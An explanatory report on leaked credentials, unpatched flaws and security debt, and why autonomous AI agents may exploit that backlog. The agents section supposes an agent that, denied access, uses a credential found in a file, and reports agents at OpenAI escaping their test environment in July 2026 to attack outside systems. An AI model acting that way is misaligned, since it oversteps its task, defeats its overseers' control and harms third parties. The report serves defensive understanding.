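# Leaked Credentials and Security Debt in the Age of Autonomous AI Agents

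## Credentials, software flaws, AI agents and the argument that joins them

An outsider can break into a computer system by logging in as an authorized user or by using a software flaw to bypass the login. Both methods depend on other people's lapses, which accumulate. Companies lose customers' passwords in breaches, and many customers keep using them. Programmers leave keys in code that strangers can read. Vendors fix flaws in their products, but some machines never receive the fixes. Security debt means the weaknesses that an owner knows about, or could know about, and could have removed. As far as anyone can tell, much of this debt has gone unexploited for years. The concern is that AI systems able to carry out long technical tasks on their own will change that.

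### Credentials

Broadly, a credential is anything that proves to a system who is asking for access. NIST's *Glossary*, the US standards institute's list of digital identity terms, defines it more narrowly as the record that ties an identity to an "authenticator", which is the thing the user holds and presents. The broad sense is more useful here because an attacker cares only about what the system will accept.

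The most familiar credential is the password, which a person memorises. Software needs credentials too. When a shop's website charges a card, it has to prove to the payment company's software that it acts for the shop. It usually does this with an API key, a long random string (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Credentials that software uses are called secrets, and they are harder to replace than passwords. A person who notices a strange login can change their password in a minute, but a key may be stored in a dozen programs that all stop working when somebody cancels it, and the employee who created it may have left the company.

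After a user logs in, the browser holds a temporary value, the session secret, and sends it with each request until the session ends. This saves the user from retyping the password on every page, but anyone who copies the value can pose as the user without knowing the password. This is why infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved data from infected computers, take login sessions as well as passwords.

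Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of three kinds of proof, which are something the user knows, something the user has, and something the user is. Two passwords don't qualify because both are things the user knows, but a password plus a fingerprint does. A leaked password is then not enough to open the account, but gaps remain. The session secret is created after the check, so a thief who copies it bypasses the check. A program that runs unattended has no phone on which to approve a login, so a software key often works alone. A fake login page can also collect a one-time code as easily as a password. Methods that NIST calls phishing-resistant prevent this because the protocol itself keeps the proof from an impostor, even if the user is careless.

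A stolen short-term credential is useful to an attacker for a limited period, but a long-term one lets the attacker impersonate its owner until someone resets it manually. A leak from 2021 therefore matters today only to the extent that it contained long-term credentials that nobody has reset.

### The life of a software flaw

In this invented example, a firm called Northgate sells a file-sharing server to thousands of offices. In 2019 one of its programmers leaves out a check, which lets anyone who can reach the server over the internet read files without logging in. Nobody notices the flaw for almost seven years.

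In March 2026 a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to Northgate. The finder customarily gives the vendor a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public, according to *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in this field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register that the non-profit MITRE runs and the US cyber defence agency CISA sponsors. Any of a large group of authorised organisations, including software vendors, can reserve a number and later publish the record, which needs a description and at least one public reference. The number identifies the flaw but does not indicate whether anyone has used it in an attack.

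Northgate releases a patch, a corrected version of the software, in late June. That is an ordinary pace. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from one disclosure programme, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

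A few days after the patch, somebody publishes an exploit, which is code or instructions that use the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Researchers and vendors routinely exchange such code because it shows the vendor what to repair. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* treats publication as making attacks more likely, but not as a sign that one has happened or will happen.

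In July an intruder uses the exploit on a law firm, and CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. To list a flaw, CISA requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy that the owner can apply. Exploitation includes failed attempts, even against a decoy machine, but not research or scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. The listing puts particular pressure on US federal agencies. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires them to rank repairs by whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the machine faces the internet, whether an attacker could automate the exploit and how much control it would give. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reported that the most serious cases now have a deadline of three calendar days, partly because hackers use AI.

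The law firm has no such deadline, and neither do most of Northgate's customers. Some install the patch that week. Others keep postponing it until a quiet weekend, or have forgotten that the server exists. Others run an old version that Northgate no longer supports and will never patch, and CISA advises them to take the product off the network. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement showing that, in companies, a patch for the software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them.

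From 2019 until March 2026, Northgate's flaw was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. An attacker has to discover or buy a zero-day. After June the flaw is public and a fix exists, so an attacker needs only a machine whose owner has not applied the fix. That machine is part of its owner's security debt, while a zero-day is not, because nobody can be blamed for failing to fix a flaw that nobody responsible knew about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the wider term technical debt, which its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* defines as the backlog of technical problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products.

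### Agents, and two meanings of acting alone

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools, such as a browser or a command line, and pursue a goal over many steps. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents similarly and adds that people can deploy them with little or no human oversight. A chatbot can explain an error message to a technician, while an agent can run the command, read the error, change the command and try again, repeating this for hours.

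An agent's autonomy depends on how much of the work a human still does. Lbath and colleagues rate this on a scale from A0 to A5, modelled on the levels of driving automation. At A2, the system carries out steps that a person has specified. At A4, it completes the task on a given target with no human help, and at A5 it also picks its own targets. By their account, systems reached A4 in mid-2025 at finding flaws and proving them real. The scale does not cover what an intruder does next inside a network, so a high rating does not show that an agent can complete a break-in.

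An agent can be fully autonomous in this sense and still do exactly what a criminal told it to do. The criminal names a victim in the evening and reads the results in the morning. A different problem arises when an agent takes access that nobody asked it to take. For example, an employee gives an agent an ordinary task, and when the agent is denied access to a system, it finds a working credential in a file and uses it. The NIST request for information covers this kind of risk. Alongside agents that outsiders hijack, it lists uncompromised models whose own behaviour threatens security, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. In one recorded case, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

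The two cases call for different remedies. When a criminal is using the agent, police can arrest the criminal and the developer can close the account. When an agent exceeds its task, the person in charge wants it to stop and may be able to stop it. This second case doesn't require a criminal, so it could happen in any office that uses agents. In both cases, old keys and unpatched machines are within the agent's reach.

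### The argument

In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as attributing the danger not to new methods of attack but to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit at scale. In its own release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap". This reasoning, extended to leaked credentials, has four premises.

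1. The stock of leaked credentials that still work, and of known flaws that owners have not repaired, is large and long-lived.
2. Much of that stock has gone unused because finding and combining the usable pieces takes skilled human labour, which is scarce.
3. AI agents can supply that labour cheaply, and can chain what they find, using one limited weakness to gain the access needed for the next.
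4. Defenders will not clear the stock faster than attackers learn to use it.

The conclusion is that the risk of break-ins rises even if nobody ever finds another new flaw.

The number of break-ins through old openings equals the number of openings that would work multiplied by the share that somebody uses. The argument is that agents raise this share. If it rose from one in a hundred to three in a hundred, defenders would have to remove two thirds of the working openings to keep the number of break-ins the same. The premises establish the direction of the change but not its size, and each of them could be wrong.

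The argument needs a large stock of usable access, meaning weaknesses that an attacker can find and reach, that still work, and that are worth the effort of using. A leaked password may belong to an account that closed years ago, and an unpatched server may be unreachable from outside. Evidence that owners cancel most leaked keys within days, or that attackers can't reach most unpatched machines, would undermine the premise, however many keys and machines are listed. Some evidence supports it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon figure that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

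Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) state the claim about scarce labour most fully in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. Criminals who want money can put great effort into one rich victim or spread a crude attack over millions of poor ones, but the cost of human effort keeps them from doing both. A program with 10,000 users costs less to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so they mostly leave it alone. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker "constrained primarily by human labor". Both papers start from this assumption about the attacker and do not establish it by measurement.

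Other explanations fit the same facts. The unused openings may lead to nothing worth stealing, or criminals may have more access than they can turn into money, or they may fear arrest. Labour was never the obstacle to using some credentials. Credential stuffing, in which attackers try login pairs leaked from one service on other services, needs only a simple script. A password that has survived years of it may be protected by multi-factor authentication or belong to an empty account. A glut of cheap, unsold access on criminal markets would count against the premise, since it would mean that finding openings is not what limits attackers.

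Agents' ability to do the work is the easiest premise to test directly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking exercises from an earlier RAND study, in which people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder ones. An agent running on models available in April 2026 solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of security. In May the NCSC still attributed such feats to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", and if expertise remains necessary outside the laboratory, the labour shortage has eased less than the RAND result implies. By December, the NCSC was telling all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier models had changed their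 risk. Nobody was defending the RAND targets, however, and the premise would fail if agents were regularly caught when someone was watching, or if they could break into a system but not use that access to go further.

The last premise concerns a race, in which defenders also have AI agents, along with the source code and the right to change it. Lbath and colleagues found that the CVE records vendors issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those issued by third parties rose 1.6 times. This suggests that code owners have so far gained the most from using AI to find flaws. But a vendor's fix helps only the machines that receive it. The evidence to look for is a shrinking backlog, with a rising share of exploited flaws fully repaired, patches installed sooner after release, and leaked keys cancelled before anyone tries them.

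Some evidence about attackers already supports the sceptic. Horne's warning included an admission that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery, and Lbath and colleagues found no decrease in the time from disclosure to attack. They suggest that either defenders are coping, or attackers are not yet using agents at scale or in ways that the records capture. CISA's catalogue, one of those records, lists only flaws with a CVE number. A stolen password has none, so a wave of break-ins through old credentials could add no entries.

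The condition "even if nobody ever finds another new flaw" also doesn't match the present. The number of CVE records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Each of those flaws that has a patch adds to the security debt of every owner who hasn't installed it. Attacks on known flaws could therefore rise because there are more unpatched flaws, because attackers exploit the older ones more heavily, or both. Only heavier exploitation of the older flaws would confirm the argument. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how old each exploited weakness was and how long its owner had been able to remove it.

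## Leaked credentials and how long they keep working

A leaked credential can be misused from the day a stranger could first obtain it until the day the system stops accepting it. Owners control when that period ends but often don't know when it began.

Counts of leaked credentials tend to merge three conditions. A credential is exposed if an outsider can obtain it, valid if the system would still accept it, and useful if the access it gives is worth an attacker's effort. The argument depends on how much usable access exists, and only a credential that meets all three conditions adds to that amount.

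If an email account requires both a password and a fingerprint, a leaked password for it is exposed and still valid, because the service would accept it as the first of two proofs, but it can't open the account by itself. It still helps a thief, who now needs only one more proof and may find that the owner used the same password at a shop where it is enough to log in.

A leaked key may still work but give a thief nothing to take, as when it opens a programmer's empty test account. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, estimates that about 10% of working secrets are of this low-impact sort. Such a key can become more dangerous later, for instance if the owner copies real customer records into the test account. A key to a paid AI service may give no access to private data, but a thief can still use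 it to run models at the owner's expense.

### Where leaked credentials come from

The oldest source of leaked credentials is the password database. A website normally stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way calculation. Intruders who copy the database can't reverse the calculation, but they can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. This finds common passwords quickly but may never find long random ones. The breached site can make everyone choose a new password, so that the old one stops working there. It can't do this on other sites where its customers used the same password, and the old password may keep working on those for another ten years.

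Infostealers send the thief passwords in readable form, each with the address of the site it opens. The victim was usually still using these passwords when the infection happened. The malware takes them from the victim's device rather than a company's database, so often nobody warns the victim.

Secrets in code leak when a programmer pastes a key into a file to get something working and then publishes the file. Experts leak secrets too. *Pushed by Accident* (2022), a study of how developers handle secrets, mentions that GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, once published one of its own private server keys. Many keys have no expiry date, and deleting the file doesn't cancel them.

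Stolen login sessions expire soonest. A bank may end a session after a few minutes of inactivity, while a social network may keep one open for months. *Two exposed databases held over 3.5 billion records* (Arntz, 2026) describes a database containing both session data and passwords, which a researcher found open to anyone in November 2026. It held about 2 billion login records, and nobody could identify its owner. It is unknown how many of the sessions were still open.

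### Why counts of billions mislead

In June 2025 news outlets reported that 16 billion passwords had leaked in a record breach. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service for checking whether an email address appears in known leaks, obtained about 17% of the data. He explains in *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")* that somebody had gathered the data from the logs of many separate infostealer infections, not from a single breach. His portion had 2.7 billion rows. After he removed duplicates and rows he couldn't read, 325 million distinct combinations of site, email address and password remained, covering 109 million email addresses. His service already listed 96% of those addresses and 96% of the passwords.

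A year later, *Experts warn "colossal" breach exposes 24 billion records including personal info* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a collection that somebody had compiled from earlier leaks. The same month, Have I Been Pwned added another collection of infostealer logs. *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (Have I Been Pwned, 2026) lists hundreds of millions of records but only 56 million addresses and 124 million distinct passwords.

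The largest collection Hunt had processed shrank much less. In late 2025 he loaded lists that criminals had compiled for credential stuffing, which contained 1,957,476,021 distinct addresses and 1.3 billion distinct passwords, 625 million of them new to him. He also asked some of the owners about their listed passwords. *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes seven of their answers. Two people were still using a listed password. Most of the others had stopped using theirs about ten years earlier, and one may never have used the passwords listed against their name. Seven volunteers are too few to establish a rate, but their answers show that a list can contain working logins even when most of its passwords are no longer in use.

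A breach can also be large without exposing any credentials. In April 2026 criminals published 8.7 million customer records from the cruise company Carnival, with names, birth dates and loyalty-programme details. Have I Been Pwned already listed 85% of the email addresses. Carnival told its customers 43 days after it learned of the theft (Hunt, 2026, *1000 data breaches later the disclosure lag is worse than ever*). When stolen records include passwords, a delay that long gives thieves six weeks to use them before most victims have a reason to change them.

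### Secrets in public code

Counts of leaked secrets have a firmer basis, because software can test many secrets against the service that issued them. GitGuardian scans the code changes (commits) that programmers publish on GitHub. Its software directly recognises secrets whose format is unique to one provider. It uses machine learning to find passwords and other strings without a fixed format, and another model discards strings that only look like secrets. In 2026 the firm ran its improved filter over public code going back to 2021 to make the yearly totals comparable.

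By this method GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. AI services accounted for 1,275,105 of them, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the model provider DeepSeek. The number of commits grew faster than the number of secrets, by 43%, so programmers had not become more careless on average. Over the year, 3.2% of commits co-written with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits, but by December their leak rate had fallen to roughly the human rate.

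GitGuardian gains customers when companies worry about leaked secrets, and its report ends by offering a free trial. Its claim that the filter is about 99% accurate comes from internal tests. Filtering does matter, though. *SecretBench* (2023) ran two detection tools over 818 public code repositories and inspected all 97,479 flagged strings. Only 15,084 were real secrets, so the raw count was more than six times the number of real ones.

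A real secret may also have stopped working before anyone finds it. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), the best academic check on this, searched about 10 million popular websites for keys that any visitor could read. It tested keys for 14 services, using requests that confirm a key works without touching the owner's data, and found 1,748 working keys. Their owners included a major international bank. The software had flagged about 2 million candidates, but nearly all the rejects were ordinary strings, such as tracking numbers, that resembled GitHub keys. For services whose keys have a distinctive format, the rejects were mostly genuine keys that their owners had already cancelled, so the share of candidates that worked is more meaningful for those services than it is overall.

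| Where the secrets were | Found | Working when tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public files that connect AI models to outside tools (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 | 9% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages in 2025 (GitGuardian) | 33,185 | at least 3,760 | 11% |
| Private code servers and software stores left open to the internet (GitGuardian) | 80,000 | 10,000 | 12.5% |
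| Amazon cloud keys on public websites (Demir and colleagues) | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Keys for the payment service Stripe on public websites (Demir and colleagues) | 654 | 277 | 42% |

GitGuardian does not report what share of secrets across public GitHub still work. If 10% did, almost 3 million of those added in 2025 would be working. But the firm also says secrets on the open private servers are three to four times as likely to work as public ones, which would lower the public share to 3–5% and the total to about a million. Both estimates are rough, and both are far below the 28 million secrets added. They also exclude secrets that cannot be tested automatically. GitGuardian's customers had 1.3 million of these, and the firm scored 17,000 of them as critical.

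### The half-life of a working secret

In January 2025, GitGuardian retested the secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked. A year later, over 64% still did. These shares are much higher than those in the table because the retests cover only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first checked them, while the table covers everything that scanners found, including keys that no longer worked. Together, the figures suggest that most leaked secrets have stopped working by the time anyone tests them, but that the rest tend to keep working for years.

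The retest gives a rough idea of how slowly. If 70% worked at the start of the year and 64% at the end, then 64/70, or about 91%, of the survivors lasted the year. Suppose that owners go on cancelling the same proportion each year. The half-life, meaning the time until half of the survivors have stopped working, is then

ln 2 ÷ ln(70/64) ≈ 0.693 ÷ 0.090 ≈ 7.7 years.

If the same share of the remaining secrets stops working each year, half of the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2026 will still work in the autumn of 2033. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, because GitGuardian published only "nearly 70%" and "over 64%". With 69.5% and 64.5%, the half-life is a little over nine years rather than just under eight.

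The assumption of a constant rate probably fails for young leaks. GitGuardian also published a chart of secrets still valid after exposure, which appears to group them by the year of the leak: 77% for 2025, 70% for 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. If that reading is right, owners had cancelled almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets within about six months on average, and the share still valid fell much more slowly after that, so owners who cancel a leaked secret usually do so early. Cancellation also improved slightly between the 2022 and 2023 groups. In January 2026, 66% of the 2023 secrets were still valid, compared with nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets at the same age a year earlier.

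The danger from leaked secrets that still work is harder to measure. GitGuardian doesn't state how many secrets it retested. Owners presumably cancel their most valuable keys first, so keys from abandoned projects and test accounts would make up a growing share of those that still work. The retest measures whether a secret is valid, and nobody has published a comparable long-term measure of whether old secrets are useful to an attacker.

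Demir and colleagues found shorter periods. They searched up to five years of archived web pages for keys that worked in September 2025 and found the keys had been visible for 12 months on average. The keys were still exposed at that point, so their total exposure will be longer. The team then emailed the owners of the affected sites, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks, so many owners evidently hadn't known about them. GitGuardian also sent 2.5 million warnings in 2025, but its automatic emails go to the person who published the code, who may have changed jobs or may not read them.

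### The CISA leak

In May 2026 all of this happened to CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. On 13 November 2025 an employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor, had created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". According to the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it held administrator keys to three government cloud accounts and plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems. The employee had switched off the GitHub setting that stops people from publishing secrets. One expert who examined the files thought he was using GitHub to copy work between two computers. CISA later said he wanted to set up cloud infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

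GitGuardian's system sent nine automatic alerts and got no answer. On 15 May one of its researchers, Guillaume Valadon, asked Krebs for help reaching CISA. The files went offline soon after the agency heard of them, but the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours. On 20 May a different researcher found that CISA still hadn't revoked a key that gave full access to all the code in one of its GitHub accounts. Two days later KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency was still replacing many of the other secrets.

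In its own review, published in July, CISA said that replacing the keys had taken so long because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. The agency also had no plan for a leak of this kind and had to write one during the response. This helps explain the long half-life of leaked credentials. An agency with security staff, national press coverage and letters from Congress needed more than a week to replace its keys, and a small company that gets an automatic email has much less reason to start.

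According to KrebsOnSecurity, CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environments. The credentials had been public for six months, although the most sensitive ones seem to have appeared only in late April.

### How soon strangers try a leaked key

Researchers measure how quickly attackers use leaked credentials by publishing decoy keys, called honeypots, that lead only to monitored accounts. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes an experiment by the security firm Cybenari in which somebody used a key planted on GitHub within 127 seconds. On two sites where programmers share packages of code, it took 119 and 60 seconds. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports an earlier test in which attackers needed one minute. Attackers this fast must be using software to watch for new keys, so a programmer who notices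 the mistake hours later is too late.

Other leaks have to be read before anyone can use them. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes how researchers left cloud storage folders open to the public, some with a text document containing the password to a decoy server. The researchers changed the password every hour so that they could tell from a login who had downloaded the document. According to a summary by APNIC (2024), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, people with malicious intent read and understood the files. Amazon, which hosted the folders, took nine days to warn the researchers, and warned them about only two of the 120 folders.

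These experiments suggest that the stock of unused credentials may be smaller or less valuable than it looks. If criminals try a new key within two minutes, a key that still works after four years may be in quiet use, or many people may have tried it and found it worthless. A validity test can't detect either. But the fastest results come from cloud keys planted where criminals watch most closely, so they are weak evidence about a key to an obscure service or a password in the middle of a long document. And by the agency's account, nobody used the CISA credentials, even though they were exposed in one of the most closely watched places.

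### Reused passwords and credential stuffing

The damage from a leaked password usually happens on sites other than the one that leaked it, because attackers try the same login there, a practice called credential stuffing. Most attempts fail because the person has no account on the other site or chose a different password there, but each attempt costs almost nothing.

The Google study *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas et al., 2017) compared stolen passwords with those that Google users had at the time. About 7% of the passwords from other companies' breaches matched the victim's Google password, compared with 12% of those that malware had recorded from the victim's keyboard and 25% of those that victims had typed into fake login pages. Everyone in these comparisons had a Google account. Most addresses on a stolen list don't belong to customers of an ordinary shop, so fewer logins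 work there. Security companies commonly quote success rates of 0.1% to 2%, which would open 1,000 to 20,000 accounts from a list of a million logins, but they usually don't publish how they measured these rates.

Two years later, in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing with Password Breach Alerting* (2019), Thomas and a larger team described a browser extension they had released that warned people who logged in with a username and password known to have leaked together. Almost 670,000 people used it, and 1.5% of their 21 million logins set off a warning. Users responded to 26% of the warnings by choosing a new password.

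In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported a far higher figure, with 41% of successful logins to the sites it examined using a leaked password. Most of the gap probably comes from the method. Cloudflare checked whether the password had appeared in any known leak, whoever it belonged to, and a popular password will always have leaked from somebody. Google's extension required the same person's username and password together, which is what credential stuffing needs. The two figures don't show that reuse grew 27-fold in six years. Verizon's research on credential stuffing, also from 2025, measured reuse directly in infostealer logs. For the typical victim, only 49% of the passwords saved for different services were distinct.

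Over several months in 2023, attackers used credential stuffing to log in to about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, roughly 0.1% of its customers. The owners of these accounts had reused passwords. Because 23andMe let customers see information about their genetic relatives, the attackers were able to collect data on about 6.9 million people, nearly 500 for each account. Even customers with strong, unique passwords could lose their data this way if a distant relative had reused one. The company had offered a second login step as an option, but made it compulsory only after the attack.

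In 2024, intruders used passwords stolen by infostealers to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other firms, and copied the data they found. The victims included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and AT&T, which lost records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Mandiant found no break-in to Snowflake's own systems. Many customers hadn't changed the stolen passwords in years, and the accounts the intruders entered had no second factor. An attacker who used AI tools against FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 also relied on logins protected only by a password.

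Some of the infections were on contractors' personal computers, which their owners also used for games and pirated software. The customers whose data was at stake did not control these computers and probably could not have known they were infected, but they could have required a second factor or changed the passwords at any time. Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the intruders used had previously had credentials exposed. The earliest infection dated from November 2020, more than three years before the thefts.

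## Security debt in unpatched and outdated systems

Some of the Snowflake customers went three years without replacing a stolen password. Owners also leave software flaws unfixed for that long. Security specialists call the accumulated weaknesses a debt, a term they borrowed from programmers.

### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, according to *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, a list of his work. In the metaphor, a team that releases code before it fully understands the problem is like a company that borrows money. The team gets its product sooner and repays the debt by rewriting the code later. Until then, the interest is the extra time it takes to change badly arranged code. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid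 it promptly. Later writers broadened the term, and *Managing Technical Debt* applies it to shortcuts that engineers take at any stage, for instance to meet a release date or save on tools.

Veracode, which sells code-testing tools, defines security debt as flaws left unfixed for more than a year. Veracode (2024) found such debt in 71% of organisations and 42% of applications, and its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) put the shares at 82% and 49%. The age limit makes the debt easy to count and separates ordinary repair work from problems that, according to Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs*, have already gone unfixed through several planning cycles. But the 82% includes organisations with only a single flaw older than a year, and the measure leaves out a flaw that attackers exploit two weeks after the patch comes out.

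Here, security debt means a known or knowable weakness, of any age, that the owner could have removed but left in place. It includes an unpatched server, a leaked key that still works, and a router whose maker has stopped issuing patches, since the owner could replace the router. Debt defined this way is harder to count than debt defined by age, because someone has to judge what the owner could have known and done.

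Security debt differs from financial debt in several ways. A borrower knows about a loan, but a company may have forgotten that it owns a server, or may not know that a product it bought contains a flawed component. Cunningham's programmers noticed the effects of their debt every working day, whereas an unpatched server runs as well as a patched one and costs nothing extra until somebody breaks in. There is also no repayment schedule, because attackers choose when to exploit a flaw and can hit thousands of owners in the same week. Some of the harm falls on people who had no part in creating the debt, such as the AT&T customers whose call records the Snowflake intruders took.

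In *Security Stagflation*, Sean Atkinson, security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, asks organisations to give each postponed repair a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. He does not consider a deferral without an expiry date to be a risk decision. He also asks organisations to reopen the decision if CISA lists the flaw or somebody publishes an exploit.

### How much goes unrepaired

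Veracode's figures cover flaws in the applications that organisations build, including flaws in third-party components. Half of these flaws are still open after 243 days, 42% after a year, 28% after two years and 10% after five. The older a flaw is, the less likely it is to be fixed. Owners fix 58% of flaws in the first year but only a third of the remaining ones in the second. If they fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws, a half-life of 243 days would leave about 35% open after one year, 12% after two and less than 1% after five. Owners of leaked keys show a similar pattern, tending to cancel them either early or not for years.

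Veracode's data only partly support the idea that old debt matters less than its size suggests because owners fix the dangerous flaws first and leave the trivial ones. The share of organisations with year-old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit rose from 50% to 60% in a year.

For products that organisations buy and run, the most widely cited figures come from the US telecoms company Verizon, which pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, so it predates the sharp rise in disclosed flaws in 2026. Its repair figures cover the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which attackers have already used, and come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. According to Verizon's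 *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

However, CyberScoop reports that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws, or 26% of 16, means fixing about four. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it suggests that the typical organisation fixed about as many flaws as before, while the number it left open grew from about seven to about twelve.

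The security firm Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, reached a similar conclusion by counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, although some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. About 9% of cases, or some 47 million, stayed open with no repair in prospect.

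Abbasi also reports a median of only nine days from detection to repair, unchanged from the year before. This can be consistent with Verizon's 43 days. If a company patches 95 of its 100 affected machines in the first week and the other five in the seventh, its median repair time per machine is a few days, but the full fix takes seven weeks. Until then, an intruder may need only one of the five unpatched machines to get in.

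These figures depend heavily on method. Tenable, another contributor to Verizon's data, sorted the listed flaws by product type, and its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that more than half of the affected machines remained unfixed in nearly every category. Verizon's 32-day baseline is also uncertain. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2025 edition as giving that median for flaws in network-edge devices. If the baseline covers only those devices, which organisations "worked very hard" to patch, some of the rise to 43 days comes from comparing different groups of flaws. That wouldn't change the finding that large numbers of machines still have flaws known to attackers. CyberScoop reports that during the previous year attackers had used 65% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

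### Products that will never get a patch

Once a maker ends support for a product, the only ways to clear the debt are to replace the product or disconnect it.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were infecting routers that no longer received patches. US prosecutors charged four men with renting out infected routers to customers who wanted to hide where their internet traffic came from. According to the prosecutors, one of the men's websites advertised more than 7,000 machines, and the business had earned over $46 million. A household whose router still works has no obvious reason to check when its support ended. US federal agencies have less excuse, and in February 2026 CISA gave them up to 18 months to remove unsupported devices from the edges of their networks.

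Large government systems are harder to replace. The UK's National Audit Office, in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), counted at least 228 outdated systems in government departments in March 2024, and about half had no fully funded plan to fix or replace them. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office examined the ten federal systems it judged most in need of modernisation. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run, and several had known security vulnerabilities. These cases show that an owner can know about a security debt for years, and pay heavily to keep the system running, without clearing it. The US office chose the worst cases, so its findings don't show how common such systems are.

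### Why repair is slow

Suppose a hospital runs a file-sharing server made by Northgate, a fictional vendor, and its booking system fetches documents from that server every few minutes. A patch might change the server's replies and stop the bookings. A careful administrator first tests the booking system against a patched copy of the server, then looks for an hour when the hospital can do without the server. If the employee who connected the two systems has left, somebody also has to find out what else depends on them.

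Flaws in third-party code take even longer to fix. Veracode found that half of them remain unfixed after 358 days. These flaws make up 9% of all the security debt Veracode measured but 66% of the most dangerous debt. A program may use a library, a package of ready-made code, that depends on a second library. If the flaw is in the second library, replacing it can break the first, and the company may have to rewrite its own program.

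Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten the time people need to test a patch, release it and get it onto every affected machine. Atkinson cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. Besides the flaws the organisers had planted, they found 18 real ones and produced patches for 11.

Some security debt can be fixed without a patch, so testing and downtime can't fully explain the delays. Verizon also examined suppliers' cloud accounts, where the owner can replace a weak password or remove an excessive permission in the settings. Suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of these problems. A likely reason is that the customer whose data is at risk can't change the supplier's settings, and the supplier has little reason to hurry.

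According to Abbasi, a minority of organisations regularly patch dangerous flaws before CISA lists them, so faster repair is possible. He also relays Verizon's suggestion that its figures may reflect a natural limit on how fast people can sort, schedule and approve repairs. Both may be right, since an organisation with a fixed capacity for repairs can still choose better which flaws to fix first.

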